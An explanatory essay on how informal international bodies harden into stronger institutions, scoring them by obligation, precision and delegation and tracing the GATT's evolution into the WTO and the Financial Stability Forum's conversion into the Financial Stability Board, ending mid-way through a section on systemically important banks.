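# Informal international bodies that gradually hardened into strong institutions

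## What it means for an international body to harden

International bodies are standing arrangements through which governments deal with problems that none can settle alone, such as trade, banking, disease and pollution. Some had a founding treaty, a headquarters and employees from their first day. Others began as a provisional deal, an advisory panel or a private meeting of officials, and acquired rules, staff and authority over years or decades. A body hardens as it gradually gains binding or more precise rules, delegated powers, permanent staff or monitoring, or as its members come to do what it asks. These gains often arrive separately, which is much of the reason it is hard to judge whether a body has become strong.

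### Treaties, soft law and secretariats

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments sign it and then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Once it enters into force, each party must perform it in good faith, even where domestic law conflicts with it, and a state that breaks it owes reparation to the states it injures. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

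Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, guidelines and memoranda of understanding. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, show how odd this practice is by comparing it with business. Large companies rarely negotiate an important final deal for months and then sign it on the condition that no court may enforce it, while governments routinely make such agreements. Some scholars use the term more widely. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, also call a binding treaty soft if its content is vague or if no third party interprets it. The narrower meaning is more useful for following one body over time, because it separates legal status from everything else that may change.

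A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares a body's meetings, texts and reviews, and many bodies have none. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal intergovernmental organization as a high-level association of three or more states that rests on explicitly shared expectations rather than a treaty and meets repeatedly without a secretariat. A formal organization has both a treaty and a secretariat. Many real bodies have only one of these, and Vabulas and Snidal treat the two categories as ideal types on a continuum. Their definition excludes lower-level networks of regulators and technical officials. In looser usage, the term covers any body in which states meet regularly without a founding treaty, even if it has a small staff.

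### Scoring a body

An international body can harden by degrees, so asking only whether its instruments are binding is too coarse a test. Abbott and colleagues proposed a scale they call legalization, the degree to which rules are obligatory, precise and interpreted by a third party.

Obligation concerns whether a state must answer legally for breaking a commitment. An unconditional treaty duty ranks highest. Treaties with reservations and escape clauses rank lower, and treaty language that only asks states to "endeavor" to do something ranks quite low, above only recommendations and, at the bottom, texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to bind themselves.

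Precision is how narrowly a rule defines compliance. A speed limit mostly settles in advance what counts as a violation, while a ban on reckless driving leaves that decision to whoever judges the driver. Precision matters more between states than within one, because in most fields no international court or agency can interpret a vague rule, so the governments it should restrain interpret it themselves. But a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that a "drive slowly" sign may slow a driver who normally does 50 miles per hour, while a limit of 55 would not.

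Delegation is the authority that states give to third parties. For disputes, it ranges from plain bargaining, through mediation and non-binding arbitration, to courts that issue binding rulings and hear private parties directly. For rule-making, it ranges from a forum for talks, through recommendations and technical standards, to binding regulations with central enforcement.

Each dimension can change without the others, and they sometimes move in opposite directions. A court that applies a vague rule has a lot of power, so governments that distrust the court have a reason to write the rule precisely. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that high precision is a sign of strong legalization but may be a sign of weak delegation. Abbott and colleagues rank the possible combinations, giving obligation the most weight, delegation less and precision the least, but they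 warn against reading the ranking strictly.

Their scheme has no separate place for permanent staff and a budget, and it counts monitoring and enforcement as levels on the delegation scale. All three are worth scoring separately. Staff paid by the body itself, rather than lent by the year's host, keep the files, draft texts between meetings and have a personal interest in the body's survival. Governments hesitate to hire such staff because, as Vabulas and Snidal note, a permanent bureaucracy can start to pursue its own aims. Monitoring ranges from confidential self-reports to visits by outsiders who publish what they find. Consequences for non-compliance include those that Guzman and Meyer list, which are a damaged reputation, retaliation, and other states ceasing to comply in return. A body can also withhold technical help or a place at its meetings, and banks, insurers or customers may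 punish a non-compliant state without any government asking them to. Guzman (2003) had already treated treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as distinct design choices, each of which increases what a state loses by breaking an agreement.

### Form and effect

A body may have all of this on paper while its members ignore it. A body hardens in form when its legal status changes, such as when it gains a treaty, a charter or a court-like procedure. It hardens in effect when states and firms follow its output more, whatever its legal status. Abbott and colleagues kept compliance out of their definition of legalization because a measure that included compliance could not be used to test whether legalization produces it.

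A treaty's written enforcement provisions do not always match how it is enforced in practice. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, introduces two studies that show this. Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties, predicted from the nature of each problem which ones should contain enforcement provisions, and looked closely at those that unexpectedly had none. These treaties were enforced anyway, sometimes through another organization to which the treaty was tied and sometimes by a great power acting alone. Marcoux and Urpelainen found evidence of the reverse in environmental treaties. In their account, governments under pressure from campaigners at home write impressive sanctions into the text, and the states that could face those sanctions agree because they are fairly confident that nobody will ever apply them.

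Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. A body that recommends what its members already do will have perfect compliance and no influence. Showing that a body has hardened in effect therefore requires some reason to think that its members would otherwise have behaved differently.

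Each feature scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it is strong. Suppose the transport ministers of twelve coastal states meet once a year to discuss ferry accidents. At the start they issue a statement urging "adequate" inspections, which scores 0. Four of the twelve states already inspect every ferry annually.

After a few years the ministers sign and ratify a charter, a short treaty that obliges members to take "appropriate steps" on ferry safety. Obligation rises to 1, because the duty is binding but weak. Everything else stays the same, including the number of states that inspect.

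Next they use annual dues to pay for a permanent office of six engineers. The engineers draft a standard that calls for an independent inspector to examine each hull every twelve months, and the ministers adopt it as a recommendation. Precision goes to 2, staff to 2, and delegation to 1, since the office now drafts the rules. Two governments that lacked the expertise to write such a rule copy it into national law.

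The next step is peer review, in which officials of other members assess one member's conduct and a report is published. Nobody's legal duties change, but insurers read the reports and charge more to cover ferries from countries with poor ones, and four more governments adopt the standard.

Finally, the ministers create a panel of independent jurists who can hear complaints under the charter and issue binding rulings. A state that wins may close its ports to the loser's ferries. The panel receives no complaints in its first six years, but it would probably use the engineers' standard to interpret "appropriate steps", so a recommendation could have legal consequences without becoming binding. Guzman and Meyer include this kind of influence on how binding rules are interpreted in their definition of soft law.

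| Stage | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Staff and budget | Monitoring | Consequences | Total (of 12) | States following the standard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Charter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Published reviews | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Dispute panel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 10 |

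The charter and the panel were the most visible legal steps, but states' conduct did not change after either. The largest rise in compliance followed the reviews, which changed no one's legal position. If the ministers had skipped both the charter and the panel, the body would score 8 and might still have ten states following its standard. The unused panel may be useless, or fear of a case may be what keeps those ten states compliant, and the table does not show which. The totals are also somewhat suspect because a point for staff and a point for obligation measure different things, so the scores in each column are more informative than their sum.

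### Why states start informally, and what they give up

In *Low-Cost Institutions*, published by E-International Relations, Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude argue that informal bodies appeal to governments mainly because they are cheaper and easier than treaty-based ones to create, run, change and leave. They also take less political effort at home, because a body without a treaty needs no ratification and often starts work without the legislature or the public noticing. Governments also give up less of their freedom to decide for themselves in sensitive fields, which is known as a lower "sovereignty cost". These features suit ministers who want to act this year with a few like-minded partners and without the states likely to obstruct them.

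Uncertainty also favors informality. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that when governments know little about each other's wishes or about the problem itself, an informal body gives them a low-risk place to look for common ground. Guzman and Meyer add two economic reasons. First, governments that doubt whether today's rule will suit future conditions may prefer one they can revise without a formal renegotiation. Second, punishment between states is wasteful. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company, but when a state loses its reputation or suffers retaliation, nobody receives what it loses. If some violations are likely anyway, a weaker commitment can leave both sides better off.

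These explanations concern what governments want. Manulak and Snidal (2020), in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, instead argue that new communication technology made it cheaper and easier to coordinate without a central organization. Stone puts more weight on power and sees informality largely as a concession to strong states, which can override the ordinary procedure when their vital interests are at stake. Weaker states accept this in return for more formal control in normal times than their strength would earn them. If he is right, a powerful state may resist hardening even after the uncertainty has gone.

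Governments that choose an informal body mostly give up credibility. According to Abbott and Faude, low-cost institutions cannot adopt binding rules or carry out strong monitoring and enforcement, so they suit problems where members have little reason to cheat. They do badly where states fight over who gains, where members gain by breaking the deal, and where violations are hard to detect. The claim about binding rules is true by definition, but the claim about monitoring looks too strong, since members can agree to inspect one another without a treaty, as the ferry ministers could have done.

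### Stepping stone or substitute

Scholars disagree about what soft law leads to. Shaffer and Pollack sort the literature into three schools. Legal positivists, who hold that law is binding by definition, tend to regard soft law as second best, useful mainly as a step toward a treaty or a fallback when treaty talks fail. Rationalists, who explain institutions by the interests of the states that design them, think the answer depends on the problem. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, the leading rationalists on this question, describe several routes to deeper cooperation: a vague framework treaty that gains detail, an agreement among a few states that gains members, and a non-binding instrument that becomes binding. But they also hold that soft law is often preferable in its own right. Constructivists, who think that contact between states changes their interests, expect soft law to build trust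 and shared norms, which may later harden into binding rules once states have fewer doubts.

Shaffer and Pollack think all three schools missed that governments also use soft law to undermine hard law they dislike, and hard law to undermine soft law. They argue that the two build on each other mainly where the powerful states agree and do not fight much over the distribution of gains. Vabulas and Snidal similarly argue in their earlier paper that an informal body may grow into a formal one, but that some states back the informal body to prevent a formal one, and that trying to formalize an arrangement that works can wreck it.

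Recent studies seem at first to disagree about how often informal bodies harden. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) traced networks that enthusiasts had promoted in the early 2000s as nimble alternatives to traditional organizations. Many later added or enlarged secretariats, admitted dissenting countries, and obtained legal immunities for their staff and assets. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) found, by contrast, that states typically use informal bodies for long periods without formalizing them. In *Informality in Global Governance*, Abbott and Biersteker take a middle position, arguing that informal bodies often become more formal, and that many formal institutions were once informal, but that this is not inevitable.

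Much of the conflict comes from what each pair counted. Daugirdas and Linos studied celebrated networks, which had already attracted money and attention, so their sample probably overstates how often networks harden. They also counted gains that fall well short of a treaty. By their measure, a network that hires twenty people and admits thirty new members has hardened, even though it may still have no power to bind anyone.

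## How accumulated rulings and one final bargain turned the GATT into the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with a founding treaty, a permanent staff and an appeals body whose rulings a losing government could not veto. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had none of these when it took effect in January 1948. The procedure for settling disputes developed slowly, largely through case law, which is how a common account explains the whole change from GATT to WTO. But governments removed the veto in a single negotiation, and the two powers with the largest markets pressed the others hard to accept the result.

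### A stopgap that outlived its parent

In 1947 twenty-three governments agreed in the GATT to cut tariffs and follow common trade rules. They meant it to be the first part of a larger International Trade Organization (ITO), which would supply the voting procedures, staff and detailed dispute rules that the GATT lacked. As Patterson and Patterson explain in *The Road from GATT to MTO* (1994), members accepted the agreement through a Protocol of Provisional Application, which bound them only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". This spared governments formal ratification and let them keep older laws that conflicted with the rules. The United States, for instance, could keep reserving cargo between its own ports for American ships.

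Negotiators finished the ITO's charter at Havana in 1948, but it never came into force. Toye's *The International Trade Organization* attributes this chiefly to domestic opposition in the United States, which led the Truman administration to stop seeking congressional approval by the end of 1950. This left the GATT with no parent organization and no employees of its own. Governments had set up an interim commission to prepare for the ITO, and its small secretariat, which had been serving the GATT in the meantime, continued to do so. Although nobody expected the ITO to be created anymore, the staff formally worked for the commission until the WTO replaced the GATT.

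In 1955 members tried again with a modest Organization for Trade Cooperation, which would have given the GATT a proper legal basis. The United States would not accept it, and according to Patterson and Patterson, the other members apparently did not feel strongly enough to insist.

In 1960 the GATT's members created a Council to run business between annual sessions, although the agreement mentions no organ except the members acting together, as Curzon Price notes in *New Institutional Developments in GATT* (1992). They also mostly stopped voting. The agreement provides for majority decisions, but from 1959 the chairman normally took the sense of the meeting instead, and a text passed if no member maintained an objection. This rule, called positive consensus, suited a small group, but it gave every member, including one that had just lost a dispute, a veto that the treaty did not provide.

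### From the chairman's chair to panels of experts

The GATT's main provision on disputes, Article XXIII, takes up two paragraphs and does not mention judges or panels. A member that thinks another has "nullified or impaired" its benefits must first consult the other government. If that fails, it can turn to the members acting jointly, who investigate and then make recommendations or a ruling. In serious cases, they may let it suspend trade concessions to the offender.

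GATT members improvised ways to settle disputes. When the Netherlands complained about Cuba's consular taxes in 1948, the chairman of the session ruled on the matter. Members then began referring disputes to working parties of five to seven governments, including the two in dispute. During the 1950s they moved to panels, whose members came from governments outside the dispute and occasionally from universities or national courts. The WTO's *GATT disputes*, a history published in 2018 for the agreement's seventieth anniversary, shows that panels of three independent experts became standard. The WTO still uses such panels for first rulings.

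Members also had to decide what should follow a ruling. In 1951 a working party found that American limits on dairy imports hurt the Netherlands and Denmark badly enough to justify retaliation, but it advised them to give the United States a reasonable time to change its policy. A year later the limits were still in place, so the Dutch asked to cap their imports of American wheat flour at 57,000 tons. Members authorized a cap of 60,000. The Dutch never applied it, and members did not authorize retaliation under the GATT again.

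Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, traces how a general approach grew out of such cases. In 1955 a working party rejected the idea that compensation was as good as removing an illegal measure. In 1962 a panel on Uruguay's complaint against fifteen developed countries said that the defendant would first receive a recommendation to remove the measure, and that the complainant could ask to retaliate if the defendant did not comply. A 1965 secretariat note described this as the normal course of a dispute. Vidigal concludes that the secretariat and the adjudicators designed the system more than the member governments did. That seems overstated, since governments sat on the working parties, adopted the reports and could have rejected the approach at any point. But he does show that the rules members later wrote for disputes largely recorded what officials already did.

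The growth was far from steady. Governments filed only seven complaints in the 1960s. Dozens of developing countries joined that decade with problems unlike those of the founders, and the GATT's first two heads, Eric Wyndham White and Olivier Long, both believed strict legalism did little to open up trade.

Adjudication revived in the 1970s at American urging. In 1979, at the end of the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, members adopted an understanding that gave panels a formal basis for the first time and annexed a description of "customary practice". The understanding required panels to assess facts and law objectively and to issue written findings. In the early 1980s the secretariat set up its first legal office, so that the trade diplomats who served on panels no longer had to draft opinions with little legal help.

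In April 1989, members agreed, on a trial basis, to standard terms of reference for panels and to a rule that the Council would normally set up a panel by the second meeting at which a complainant asked for one. A defendant could no longer stop a complaint before a panel heard it. It could still block the adoption of the panel's report, and an unadopted report had no legal force.

### How well the rulings worked

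Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, counted every public request for a legal ruling in a dispute between governments from 1948 through 1989, and found 207. Because the test of a legal system is what happens to valid claims, they kept only the 139 complaints that had legal merit and a traceable outcome. The complainant had won a ruling in 67 of these, and the defendant had settled or otherwise conceded in 63. Governments had abandoned the other nine under pressure or in frustration, but the researchers themselves judged them valid. They then coded whether each complainant got all, some or none of what it was owed.

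| Period | Complaints filed | Valid, with known outcome | Fully satisfied | Fully or partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 38 | 74% | 97% |
| 1960–69 | 7 | 7 | 43% | 100% |
| 1970–79 | 32 | 19 | 47% | 95% |
| 1980–89 | 115 | 75 | 57% | 81% |
| All years | 207 | 139 | 60% | 88% |

The 88% figure depends on judgment calls. Governments dropped 27 complaints for discouraging reasons, but the researchers counted only nine of these as failures because the records on the rest were too thin. If all 27 were valid, the success rate would fall to about 78%. In nine of the successes, the defendant removed the measure for reasons unrelated to the complaint, so GATT law did not cause those outcomes. The study also covers only disputes that governments brought. For example, complaints about farm trade succeeded as often as others, but mainly because the rules barely covered the worst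 farm barriers.

Even the lower figure is impressive for a system in which the loser could veto the verdict. This is partly because the people who ran the early GATT steered it away from cases it could not win. Hudec and colleagues also suggest that a government could benefit from losing, because it could then blame GATT law when it removed a trade barrier that a domestic industry wanted to keep.

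Both forms of restraint weakened in the 1980s. Governments filed more complaints than in the previous three decades combined, and they challenged measures with strong domestic political support. Panels gave more direct answers, finding a violation in 85% of their rulings, up from 68% before 1980. Fourteen of the sixteen failures in the study date from this decade. The United States was the defendant in nine of the sixteen, although it had done the most to revive the procedure.

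According to the WTO's history, there were 316 disputes through the end of the GATT. Panels and other bodies issued 136 reports on these disputes, and members adopted 96 of them, or 71%. From 1990 on, members adopted only 11 of 27 reports.

### One dispute under both decision rules

A dispute over oilseeds shows how much the veto mattered. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had promised to let in oilseeds without tariffs, but then paid subsidies that favored domestic seeds. The United States complained in 1988. A panel found that the subsidies undermined what the United States could reasonably have expected from the tariff promise, and suggested giving the Community a reasonable time to adjust. Two years later, a second panel found that the harm continued and recommended that members consider authorizing retaliation if the United States asked for it.

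Under positive consensus, the Community was able to block the second report, and it offered to renegotiate its tariff promises instead. The two sides later disagreed about whether members had adopted the report, and the WTO's history lists its status as unresolved. The United States disputed the Community's estimate of the damage and announced tariffs of 200% on European white wine, rapeseed oil and wheat gluten. The two governments eventually settled with a separate agreement on oilseeds. The rulings had helped define the dispute, but the threat of tariffs outside the GATT procedure did much to bring about the settlement.

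Under the WTO's rule of negative consensus, members adopt a report unless all of them object. If that rule had applied to the second report, the Community could have appealed on points of law, but it could not have blocked adoption alone, and the United States had won and was unlikely to object. If the Community had then done nothing to comply, the United States could have requested permission to retaliate and received it under the same rule. The Community could have asked arbitrators to check that the retaliation did not exceed the damage, so the United States could not have set the amount alone.

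The Community would still not have had to abolish its subsidies. The second report rested on disappointed expectations rather than a broken rule, so the Community would have needed to restore the balance, for instance with concessions on other products. No WTO rule can force a government to change its law if it would rather accept retaliation. Under negative consensus, the loser cannot block the ruling, and the winner may retaliate only up to a limit.

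### The bargain of 1986 to 1994

In the 1980s the United States increasingly acted without waiting for the GATT. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows, and in some cases requires, the president to retaliate against foreign practices that the US Trade Representative finds unfair. When a government blocked a GATT case, Washington could judge the facts itself and threaten sanctions under US law. It also used Section 301 on matters that GATT rules did not cover. In 1988 it raised tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil gave drug patents too little protection, and it lifted them after Brazil gave in.

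This gave both sides a reason to want binding rulings. According to *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009), other governments wanted a tribunal where they could challenge Section 301 sanctions. The United States wanted one that defendants could not obstruct, because its officials believed it obeyed GATT rules more than others did. Hudec's figures suggest they were wrong, and the deal may have depended on their mistake. The draft settlement of December 1991 contained automatic adoption of reports, a standing Appellate Body and a promise not to impose sanctions unilaterally.

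When ministers launched the Uruguay Round of trade talks in 1986, they asked for better monitoring and more involvement by ministers but did not mention a new organization. The legal scholar John Jackson then wrote a study for the Royal Institute of International Affairs proposing a World Trade Organization to hold the GATT and its side agreements together. The Tokyo Round had left several such agreements, each with its own signatories and often its own dispute procedure. The European Community drew heavily on Jackson when it proposed a multilateral trade organization in the spring of 1990. Canada made a similar proposal at about the same time, arguing that stronger institutions would reduce the pressure for regional blocs and unilateral action. The United States offered only a management board, which could work on a plan for a successor to the GATT. When ministers met in Brussels that December,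 the draft agreement's annex on organizational matters was blank.

Getting everyone to sign was still a problem. Ministers had agreed in 1986 to treat the results as a "single undertaking", meaning that each participant would accept all of the agreements or none. Many developing countries did not want new obligations on intellectual property and services. The other members could not bypass them by amending the GATT either, because changing its most-favored-nation clause required unanimous consent. That clause obliges a member to give every other member the best tariff treatment it gives to any country.

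According to Steinberg, American and European officials agreed in 1991 on what they called "the power play". The United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, would leave the 1947 agreement and sign a nearly identical one, the GATT 1994, as part of the WTO package. Leaving would end their duty to give most-favored-nation treatment to the 1947 agreement's remaining members. Any country that wanted that treatment back would have to accept every multilateral agreement in the package, including the ones it had refused. SUNS (1990), a Geneva bulletin that followed the talks from the developing countries' side, had reported in October 1990 that the two were circulating plans to use the single undertaking this way.

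Steinberg first argued in his 2002 article *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* that governments launch trade rounds under the formal rules of consensus but close them by using power. Every member kept its formal veto in the Uruguay Round, but the biggest importers' threat to leave the old agreement made the veto useless. A country that refused the package would have kept its rights only under an agreement that those importers had left.

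The power play is probably the main reason that developing countries accepted the rules on intellectual property, but it explains less about binding rulings, which weaker members had their own reasons to want. Hudec and colleagues had found that these countries were more likely to abandon a complaint before any ruling, and that powerful defendants could often outlast or pressure them.

### How much of it was gradual

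The panel, the reasonable period for compliance and the preference for removing a measure over offering compensation all came from practice, as did a body of case law that outlived the GATT. In 1996 the Appellate Body held that adopted GATT reports create "legitimate expectations" and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. But the important changes for a losing government came from the negotiation: automatic adoption of reports, automatic permission to retaliate, the right of appeal, a single procedure for all the agreements and the WTO itself. Curzon Price, writing during the talks, judged that the draft did "much more than codify existing practice". Even the right to a panel, introduced in 1989, came from the Uruguay Round's mid-term review.

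Practice alone was not leading to binding rulings either. Compliance fell in the 1980s, and the adoption of reports fell further in the 1990s. The veto itself had grown out of practice, when members stopped using the majority votes that the treaty provided. Left alone, the GATT might have kept producing better-reasoned reports that powerful defendants ignored.

But the forty years of rulings were probably still necessary. By 1989 members had upheld 58 of the 63 panel rulings they had considered, so governments had a fairly good idea of the kind of tribunal they were agreeing to obey. They had also seen many cases in which a veto had hurt them. The ITO and the 1955 organization were offered as finished institutions without any such record, and both failed. Two failures are weak evidence, especially since American politics explains a good deal of both. At most, the history shows that practice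 supplied the design and some of the trust, while removing the veto took an American threat that others wanted to contain and a market large enough to make refusal expensive.

### The veto returns

Governments used the new system heavily, filing 269 complaints in its first eight years. Steinberg describes how the Appellate Body filled gaps in the agreements and gave precise meanings to phrases that governments had left vague because they could not agree. Few negotiators had expected this. He sees a bias toward open trade, partly because 89% of the final reports in cases begun before 2001 found at least one violation. That figure is weak evidence, since governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and GATT panels in the 1980s had found violations almost as often. His stronger argument is that WTO members could hardly agree on new rules at all, so nobody could correct the Appellate Body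 the way a domestic legislature can overrule a court by changing the law.

The United States proposed letting the parties to a dispute jointly delete passages they disliked from draft rulings. Developing countries blocked the idea because it would have weakened the Appellate Body's independence. The United States then turned to appointments. Members adopt reports by negative consensus but still appoint judges by positive consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a judge whose rulings it objected to, and from 2017 it blocked every selection. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges for each appeal. When two terms ended in December 2019, only one judge was left, and the body could take no new cases.

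This partly restored the old veto. Members may not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges, and the case stops. The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up an interim appeal arrangement in 2020 to avoid this among themselves. Participants agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators, whose awards bind the parties without a vote. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover disputes with it.

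The United States has continued to block appointments to the Appellate Body under presidents of both parties. Law360 reported the 100th block in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Talks on reform began in 2022, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) still describes them as a search for ways to patch up the WTO. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, was not really optimistic when he told Trade β Blog, "Are we stuck? Yes. Are we frustrated? Yes" (*WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026).

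Members also disagree about plurilateral deals, which only some members join but which could offer a way around the deadlock. Trade β Blog (2026) pointed out in October that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about such deals, although two thirds of its members had joined one on investment. The tactic that closed the Uruguay Round may no longer work. Steinberg argued that by 2009 the United States and the European Union had signed so many separate trade agreements with their own most-favored-nation clauses that they could not credibly threaten to shut those partners out again.

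The United States is also using Section 301 again. On November 24, 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties that followed two Section 301 investigations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 1995 rules make it nearly impossible for the United States to block such a panel. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

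## How a financial crisis turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Forum, a discussion group of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) less than five months after world leaders asked for changes. By comparison, the GATT's members took 47 years to turn a provisional deal into the WTO. The Board got more members, a bigger staff and new tasks, and its members promised to apply international standards and review one another. These promises are not legally binding, and the Board still has no treaty.

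### Two crises, ten years apart

In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending its currency, and investors pulled their money out of Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian economies whose banks and companies had borrowed heavily in dollars. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and insurance supervisors each had their own international committee, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to governments and monitored their economies, but nobody was responsible for the financial system as a whole.

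The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how these bodies could work together better. He recommended a forum where they would all meet. According to the FSB's own history, the G7 approved the idea in Bonn in February 1999, and the Forum first met in Washington that April. Its small secretariat worked in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

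The Forum's tasks were to assess weaknesses in the financial system, to identify and oversee the action needed to fix them, and to help authorities coordinate and share information, according to the BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). Members did not commit to apply any standard or to let others examine them. By early 2009 the twelve member jurisdictions were the G7 countries, Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. China, India and Brazil were not members.

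It is hard to say how much these limits mattered when the American housing market began to fall. A stronger Forum would still have relied on the same American and European regulators who underestimated the risks in their own banks. But after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the limits were an obvious problem to fix. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, both rich and developing, called on the Forum to admit more members. On April 2, 2009, in London, they re-established it as the Financial Stability Board.

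The Board's first charter took effect on September 25, 2009, when G20 leaders endorsed it in Pittsburgh. In November 2011, at Cannes, they asked for a more permanent organization with better resources, and in June 2012 they endorsed an amended charter. On January 28, 2013, the Board established itself as a nonprofit association under Swiss law.

### What the charters changed

| | Forum, founded 1999 | Charter of September 2009 | Charter of June 2012 |
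|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 jurisdictions by early 2009, plus international bodies | 24 jurisdictions, plus EU and international bodies | The same, with six regional groups for consulting non-members |
| Decisions | No charter | Plenary of all members, by consensus; a steering committee guides work between meetings | The same, and the plenary approves the budget |
| Secretariat | Small, in Basel | Larger, in Basel, with a full-time secretary general | Secretary general has a renewable five-year term |
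| Members' commitments | No commitment to standards or reviews | Apply international standards and undergo peer review | Also take part in the monitoring of agreed reforms |
| Legal rights or obligations | None | None | None |

The commitments to standards and peer review were the biggest change. Under the *Financial Stability Board Charter*, reviewers draw on the public reports of the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which IMF and World Bank staff examine a country's banks, markets and supervisors. This gave officials outside evidence about each other from the start.

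Members were also careful about how much control they gave up. Under the April 2009 announcement, the Board was to "manage" planning for cross-border crises, but the September charter changed the verb to "support". The Forum's old task of overseeing the action needed to fix weaknesses became one of reviewing it. In April the chair alone was to choose the steering committee, but by September the plenary would choose it from the chair's proposal. Drafting habits may explain some of these edits, but each one left members with a little more control.

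The FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) added powers that the Board had already been using in part. The Board may develop standards itself where no other body covers a subject or where a problem cuts across several sectors. It reports regularly to the G20 and also reports on how far members keep their commitments, whereas the 2009 charter provided only for reports on the commitments and the evaluation process. The 2012 charter also provides for a lasting secretariat. Enough of the staff should have open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory, and a new budget committee looks for money beyond what the BIS contributes.

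Both charters end with nearly the same provision, that the text is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The Board's status as a Swiss association did not change that. This legal form, which FIFA, the world football federation, also has, lets a body own property, sign contracts and hire people in its own name. It hardened the Board's form, but through the private law of one country, and it mainly helps with administration. On the scale applied to the ferry ministers, the Forum and the Board would both score 0 for obligation, but the Board would score higher for staff and monitoring.

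### Why it took months, and why there was no treaty

The Forum already had a chair, a staff, a host that paid for them and a regular meeting of roughly the right officials. It had no treaty to amend, so existing members could admit twelve more jurisdictions by agreement. The new commitments also reused existing material. Twelve key international standards were already in circulation, and the IMF and the World Bank had been running their assessments for about a decade. The heads of the IMF and the Forum had settled how to divide their work, in a letter of November 13, 2008, just before the G20 leaders first met.

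The same governments had not gone nearly as far in 1999. The worst damage from the Asian crisis fell outside the G7, whose ministers created the Financial Stability Forum with few obligations for themselves. In 2008 their own banks were failing, and they wanted help from large developing economies that were not members. Existing members gave up little by admitting those countries, which promised in return to follow standards they had mostly not helped write.

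The economist Barry Eichengreen proposed a much stricter alternative, a World Financial Organization modeled on the WTO. Independent panels would judge whether countries met their supervisory obligations, and other members could restrict the banks of countries that did not. Leaders chose the Forum instead, probably for several reasons.

Establishing the Financial Stability Board by treaty would have taken years of drafting and ratification, and the G20 leaders wanted something to announce at their London summit. Deciding who should sign would also have been awkward. Many of the Board's members are central banks and regulators with some legal independence from their governments, and others are international committees that could not ordinarily join a treaty between states. One member, the International Accounting Standards Board, is a private body. The subject was also politically sensitive,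 because rules about failing banks affect who pays for a rescue, and legislatures guard their control over public money.

Finally, nobody knew in 2009 what the new rules should contain. Most of the detailed reforms came later, and regulators have revised several of them since. Guzman and Meyer gave this kind of uncertainty as a reason to choose soft law.

### The yearly list of systemically important banks

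Since 2011 the Board has published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could do serious damage in many countries at once. Each listed bank must hold capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses, beyond the minimum that the Basel rules set for all international banks.

The method ranks banks against each other. National supervisors collect data from the largest banks on thirteen indicators in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. For each indicator, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, calculates each bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample. A share of 1% is worth 100 points, and a bank's final score is the average of its scores in the five categories.

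Suppose a bank has 3.0% of the sample's total size, 3.2% of the links, 2.5% of the hard-to-replace services, 4.0% of the complexity and 3.3% of the cross-border business. Its score is (300 + 320 + 250 + 400 + 330) ÷ 5 = 320. This puts it in the second of five buckets, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. If these assets total $800 billion, the requirement is $12 billion. If the bank then expands its derivatives trading and its share of complexity rises to 4.6%, its score becomes 332, which moves it to the third bucket and raises the requirement to 2.0%, or $16 billion.

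On November 25, 2026, the Board published its latest list, with 29 banks. The table combines the scoring thresholds with the groupings reported in 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news article.

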